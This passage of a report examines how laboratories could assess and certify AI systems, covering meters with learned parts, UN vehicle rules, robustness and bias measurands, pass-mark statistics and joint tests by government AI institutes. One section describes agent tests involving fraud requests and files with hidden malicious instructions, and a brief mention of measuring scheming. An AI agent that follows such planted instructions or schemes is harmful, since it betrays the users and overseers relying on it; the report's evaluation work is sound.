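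Another approach starts from the law instead of a catalogue and assigns a test or an organisational control to each legal duty. Researchers tried such a mapping on an automotive system in 2025. The Act contains no assessment procedure for vehicles, so a trial like this can show at most that engineers can turn the duties into checks, not that an authority would accept the result. A mapping can also consist largely of checks on procedures, as in the data-governance part of the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues.

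### Meters with learned parts

Measuring instruments are one area where the technical requirements for assessment exist. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 covers devices such as gas meters, electricity meters and fuel pumps. Like the directive on scales, it sets numerical limits on the error of a reading, and those limits apply whether a spring, a handwritten formula or a neural network produces the reading.

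The directive also requires the manufacturer to identify and secure the software that is critical to the measurement. The instrument must be able to display which version it runs, and evidence of any intervention must remain available for a reasonable time. OIML D 31, an international guidance document for software-controlled instruments, has similar requirements for identifying and protecting software.

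A frozen model fits into this regime fairly easily. Suppose a gas meter uses a small network to correct its reading for temperature. The network has two inputs, the raw flow and the temperature, and its parameters are as easy to seal as any other numbers. The laboratory runs the meter on a test bench at, say, 50 combinations of flow and temperature and compares its readings with those of a reference meter, which serves as the test oracle.

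The learned part weakens the old reason for trusting the meter between those 50 points, but the laboratory can replace that reason by running the network alone on every combination of 1,000 flow values and 1,000 temperatures and looking for jumps in the correction. A computer finishes these million cases quickly. For a network this small, a formal verifier could also prove a limit on how fast the correction changes, which would restore the bound that physics provides for an ordinary scale.

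The method depends on having few inputs. If the instrument measures parcels with a camera, nobody can run the network on a fine grid of all possible images, so the laboratory has to sample real parcels instead. The laboratory still has an advantage over an assessor of CV-sorting software, because it can measure each parcel with a ruler to check the network's result.

A meter that keeps learning after installation does not fit these rules well. Its learned parameters affect the measurement, so each adjustment changes something the manufacturer is supposed to protect from change. An authority could allow learning within sealed limits, such as letting the network shift the reading by at most a fraction of the permitted error. A handwritten routine could enforce that limit, and the laboratory would test the meter at both extremes. Without such a limit, a laboratory test would show only how the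 meter performed when it left the factory.

### Cars under UN rules

To approve an automated driving system, authorities combine several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and colleagues note that no AI Act procedure currently applies to vehicles, so the detailed requirements come from vehicle law, much of which countries agree at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. An amendment raised its original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

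The approval is based on an audit, track tests, a drive on public roads and reports on the vehicle in use. In the audit, assessors examine the manufacturer's safety management, its hazard analysis and the evidence that the design deals with those hazards. On the track, a technical service (the laboratory that works for the approval authority) tests how the vehicle handles specified situations, such as a stationary obstacle or another car cutting in.

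The rule for cutting in is a good example of a written specification for a learned system. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

*v* / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the closing speed, and the other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For the first term, a car braking at 6 m/s² gets *v*²/12 metres closer before it matches the other vehicle's speed, and dividing that distance by *v* gives *v*/12 seconds. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid the collision whenever the gap is more than about 11.8 metres.

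With this formula, the tester knows the correct outcome of each test, whatever software drives the car. The technical service chooses the speeds and distances within the system's declared limits, so the manufacturer cannot tune the car to a published list. But the formula assumes that the car recognises the other vehicle. A track test with one or two target vehicles in good weather gives little evidence of how the car will handle trailers, unusual loads or low sun, the conditions in which a learned perception system is most likely to fail.

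The public-road test takes place in ordinary traffic, where such cases can occur, but the distance is far too short to measure rare failures. After 1,000 kilometres without a failure, the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that failures occur less than about once every 333 kilometres. The drive helps assessors notice gross faults and check that the car behaves as the documents describe.

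Reports from vehicles in use fill part of this gap. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents, report critical ones to the authority, and have a process for correcting the vehicles. If it also records the distance driven with the system switched on, the authority can calculate a failure rate from millions of kilometres instead of a thousand. This evidence becomes available only after approval, as it did with Waymo's cars, and it describes a single software version only if the manufacturer separates the data by version.

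The UN approach gets more out of the audit than a management certificate alone does, because assessors can take a hazard from the manufacturer's analysis, test it on the track, and later look for it in incident reports. For example, if the manufacturer claims that the car can handle motorcycles filtering between lanes, the technical service can test that with a motorcycle. A hazard missing from the analysis is harder to catch, because assessors who rely on that analysis may miss it in both the audit and the test.

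## What do test laboratories need before their verdicts agree?

Laboratories in Vienna and Lisbon should reach the same verdict on the same shop scale. Kuch and Kirmes explain that trade depends on this, because members of the World Trade Organization can recognise each other's test results only if accredited laboratories work in comparable and reproducible ways. Without that recognition, a company has to pay for new tests in every country. Two competent laboratories could carefully assess the same fruit recogniser and still disagree, because nobody has settled exactly what they should measure.

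Kuch and Kirmes list what is missing:

- objective measurands for bias in datasets and for the robustness and security of models (a measurand is the precisely defined quantity that a measurement should determine)
- thresholds for how much bias is acceptable and when a model counts as robust
- standard, validated test methods that work for many different systems
- reference datasets for laboratories, perhaps synthetic ones
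- certification schemes for individual sectors and technologies

### Two meanings of robustness

For a scale, the measurand is the difference in grams between the display and the true load. The robustness of an image classifier has at least two reasonable definitions. One is the share of images the model still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most harmful small change they can find. The other is how often a correct label stays correct when random noise changes the pixels.

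Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured both on the same models in *PRBench* (2025). The table shows eight versions of one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The first seven were trained on attacked images and the last on randomly altered ones. The attack is AutoAttack, a strong standard test, and the noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Stays correct under noise |
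|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 96.3% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 96.3% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.4% | 95.2% |
| MART | 82.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 96.6% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 96.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 97.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 82.3% |

Among the first seven models, AT-PR ranks last under attack but first under noise. The two rankings are nearly opposite (rank correlation about −0.68), although some models score so similarly that another training run might swap them. If a standard required "95% robustness", all seven would pass at a laboratory that tested with noise and fail at one that tested with attacks.

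Two laboratories that both test with noise still have to agree on which images to count. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model labels correctly before the noise is added, because they see no value in a model that is reliably wrong. If images that the model mislabels from the start count as failures instead, KL-PGD overtakes AT-PR, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Under the same rule but with weaker noise, up to 0.03 per pixel value, the noise-trained model comes first with 93.3%, because it mislabels far fewer unchanged images than the other seven models.

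For attacks, the definition must also specify how strong they must be. A model trained with another method, CVaR, labelled 41.8% of images correctly under one common attack but 0% under two stronger ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant rank correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary faults such as compression and changed contrast. For 19 network designs, it also compared a standard training procedure with a longer, modern one. As a share of accuracy on unchanged images, average accuracy under attack rose from 12% with standard training to 47% with the longer procedure, while accuracy on images with ordinary faults fell from 50% to 6%.

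Both definitions are valid, because a shop with a cheap, noisy camera needs the noise figure and a shop worried about fraud needs the attack figure. A standard could require both if it gave them different names.

Bias is harder because its definitions can reflect different ideas of fairness, and measurement cannot determine which one the law should use. Adel and colleagues name disparate impact, a disproportionately negative effect on one group, as the most common measure of bias from sensitive attributes such as race. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group are suitable for a job and 30 of 100 from another, and a CV-sorting program selects exactly those 90. A laboratory that compares selection rates finds that the program favours the first group two to one, while a laboratory that compares how many suitable applicants were rejected finds that there were none in either group.

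### Who sets the pass mark?

In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe AI assessment as having "an explosion of metrics without settled thresholds". They expect much of conformity assessment under the EU AI Act to rest on expert judgement, and they warn that the same duty could have different results in different member states. They recommend that assessors record how they decided what was good enough, so that later standards can build on their experience. Such records would expose disagreements between laboratories but would not resolve them until somebody used the records to set a threshold.

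A risk analysis can estimate what a given error rate would cost customers, but people still have to decide whether that cost is acceptable.

### Does 960 out of 1,000 pass?

Suppose two laboratories agree to measure accuracy on random photographs and to require at least 95%. A recogniser labels 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly. The first laboratory compares the score of 96% with the threshold and passes the recogniser.

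The second laboratory wants to be confident that the true accuracy reaches 95%. It uses a common formula for a one-sided 95% lower bound, where *s* is the score and *n* the number of photographs:

*s* − 1.645 · √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

For *s* = 0.96 and *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 94.98%, so the recogniser fails. Both laboratories have the same result but different decision rules. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass under each rule. For the cautious rule, the table uses an exact calculation instead of the approximate formula, so a system needs at least 962 correct answers to pass.

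| True accuracy | Chance of passing if the score must reach 95% | Chance of passing if the lower bound must reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 54% | 4% |
| 96% | 95% | 41% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 94% |

The simple rule puts more of the risk on the public, because a system that falls a percentage point short has a one in ten chance of approval. The cautious rule puts more of it on the maker, because a system that is a point better than required has a 59% chance of rejection. A standard for mushroom identification should probably use the cautious rule, but the simple rule may be good enough for fruit labels that a cashier can correct.

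An authority that wants to withdraw a product already on sale might take on the burden of proof and act only if the upper bound is below 95%. A system that scored 940 out of 1,000 would then stay on sale, because its upper bound is about 95.2%.

Laboratories that use a 95% lower bound also need to agree on how to calculate it. A score of 961 passes under the approximate formula but fails under the exact calculation, so two laboratories could apply the same confidence level and reach different verdicts.

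More testing reduces the risk to the maker without increasing the risk to the public. With about 3,700 photographs instead of 1,000, a system with a true accuracy of 96% would pass the cautious rule about 90% of the time. Better measurements of AI risk in general should likewise reduce the need for large safety margins, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which describes current ones as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

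### Uncertainty that more photographs cannot remove

The lower bound above accounts only for random variation in the sample. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains that uncertainty also comes from the instrument, the surroundings and the procedure, and that metrologists report an interval that reflects all of these sources. Their international reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM).

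The GUM does not fully cover classifiers. According to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), metrologists developed it for quantities, but a classifier returns a category, and "apple, plus or minus 2%" has no meaning. A companion document on conformity assessment covers categories such as pass and fail, and explains how to calculate the probability that an object conforms. For the recogniser with 960 correct answers, that probability is about 92% if the assessor starts with no opinion about its accuracy. But the document assumes fixed rules for assigning categories, so it leaves out uncertainty from training.

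An error rate measured on many photographs is a quantity, so a laboratory can state its uncertainty in the usual way. For 960 out of 1,000, the standard uncertainty from sampling is 0.62 percentage points. Suppose results from different laboratories also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, because their staff label doubtful fruit differently and their software prepares the images differently. The combined uncertainty is

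√(0.62² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.80

and the lower bound falls from 94.98% to about 94.7%. More photographs shrink only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, a score of 96% would have a lower bound of only about 95.2%. To find out whether the second term is 0.5 points or 5, several laboratories have to test the same system.

### Reference data that does not leak

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same object to many laboratories and compares their results. The accreditation system already includes such organisers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) lists them, along with producers of reference materials, at the same level as testing laboratories.

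Reference material is harder to provide for models than for scales, because a developer can train a model on any test set that becomes known. Laboratories can avoid this problem by sharing only the sampling procedure and each collecting their own photographs. Their results would differ slightly because the samples differ, but a laboratory can calculate how large a difference to expect.

An organiser could check the laboratories by sending each one the same frozen model instead of a dataset. If nine laboratories measure an error rate of about 4% and the tenth measures 9%, the tenth probably has a problem with its photographs, labels or software. Nobody sells this model, so no manufacturer has a reason to tune it to the test.

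The TraCIM service of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, already supplies reference datasets for checking ordinary software that evaluates measurements. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, suggest that a scheme for AI in measurement could benefit from TraCIM. The approach suits calculations with one right answer, such as finding the diameter of a circle from measured points, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether a photograph shows an apple.

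### When institutes tested the same model

Government AI institutes have begun to make such comparisons. In autumn 2024, the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that anyone can download. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% for the American institute, 94.8% for the British one and, at first, 89.9% for the Singaporean one.

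The institutes shared their code and records and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%. Competing commercial laboratories may be less willing to show each other their code.

Laboratories often judge agreement by dividing the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

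*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *U* is twice the standard uncertainty, and values of *E* up to 1 count as agreement. Singapore's first result and the American one give *E* ≈ 3.4, a clear sign that something was wrong. The British and American results give about 1.02, which is borderline. That figure understates their disagreement, because both institutes used the same public test, so most of the sampling uncertainty affects both results alike. With a pass mark of 95% for the raw score, the model would have failed in Britain and passed in the other two countries, even after the corrections.

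On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. All three scores are correct for the instructions used. The British score shows how the model performs with basic instructions, and the American score is closer to what the model can achieve. An assessor who certifies a product should use the instructions that the provider supplies with it.

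AI agents are harder to grade. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and several national institutes graded the records. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, and in others a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Two language models also graded the records. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%.

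The model judges were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, while some model judges passed it because it had not finished the task. People also disagreed with each other about the same records, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When graders disagree this much about single cases, a pass mark of 95% means little until they have agreed on written criteria.

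In the exercise's cybersecurity tests, the institutes varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on an agent's success rate. Running more than five attempts per task did little to reduce the uncertainty. Trials like these show which settings a standard has to fix and which it can leave to the laboratory.

### Guidance and early schemes

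NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to score all models by the same criteria, though they may adapt the instructions to each model to measure its best performance. They should also check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and can keep questions or answers private to reduce leakage.

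The guidance leaves out agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It can therefore help laboratories get the same score, but not help them decide whether that score is a pass. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

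National measurement institutes are at an earlier stage. Zeuner and Couvreur of the Swiss institute METAS are developing a scheme for AI used in measurement. It covers the operating environment, the system's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases of the product's life, which makes 15 testing steps. The customer supplies a list of requirements instead of waiting for a standard, and manufacturers are free to interpret the properties on it. Testing can therefore start now, but two products could be certified as fair under incompatible definitions of fairness.

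Thiel (2025), of PTB, calls for uniform test requirements across Europe in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, and notes that Article 15(2) of the AI Act gives metrology a role. That provision requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, but it does not require anyone to produce them. Legal metrologists have little experience with AI so far, because few regulated measuring instruments use it. *Guidance on AI and legal metrology* (2026), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), offers terminology and background material but does not prescribe tests.

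### Which gaps need research?

A standards committee could settle many of the differences between laboratories without any new science. It could choose the decision rule, the confidence level and the formula for the lower bound, and specify which images count in a robustness score, which attack software to use and how to extract answers from a model's text. Proficiency tests need an organiser and money, and thresholds need political agreement on how much harm to tolerate. EN 18286, the standard for providers' management systems, settles none of these points.

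Measurands for open-ended output need research. If laboratories graded every chatbot with the same questions and the same judge model, their scores would match but might still be poor evidence of whether the chatbot gives sound advice to real customers. The network warns in its guidance that automation can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that ordinary metrology may work for signals from hardware, while behaviour such as scheming may need methods closer to psychological testing. Researchers would have to show that a score predicts what happens in use before a laboratory could rely on it.

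Guarantees under distribution shift are another research problem. One simple guarantee already exists. Let *d* be the largest difference between the share of test inputs and the share of real inputs that fall into any one group, however somebody defines the group. If the correct answers stay the same, then for a frozen model

error rate in use ≤ error rate in the test + *d*

When evening photographs rose from 5% of the fruit recogniser's inputs to 30%, *d* was 0.25. The guarantee allows an error rate of up to 27%, but the actual rate was 6.7%. A tighter guarantee needs assumptions about which shifts can occur, and researchers have to find ones that a laboratory can check. Estimating *d* for photographs is also hard, because the groups that matter may be ones nobody has thought of.

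There is also no general method for combining evidence about components. Suppose a cutting machine has two person detectors, each certified to miss fewer than one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person less than once in a million times. If both fail on the same dark jacket, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The two certificates are compatible with either figure. Showing directly that the pair stays below one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint miss, and separate certificates are supposed to avoid that much work. Researchers would need a reliable way to use a much smaller test to bound how often the detectors fail together.
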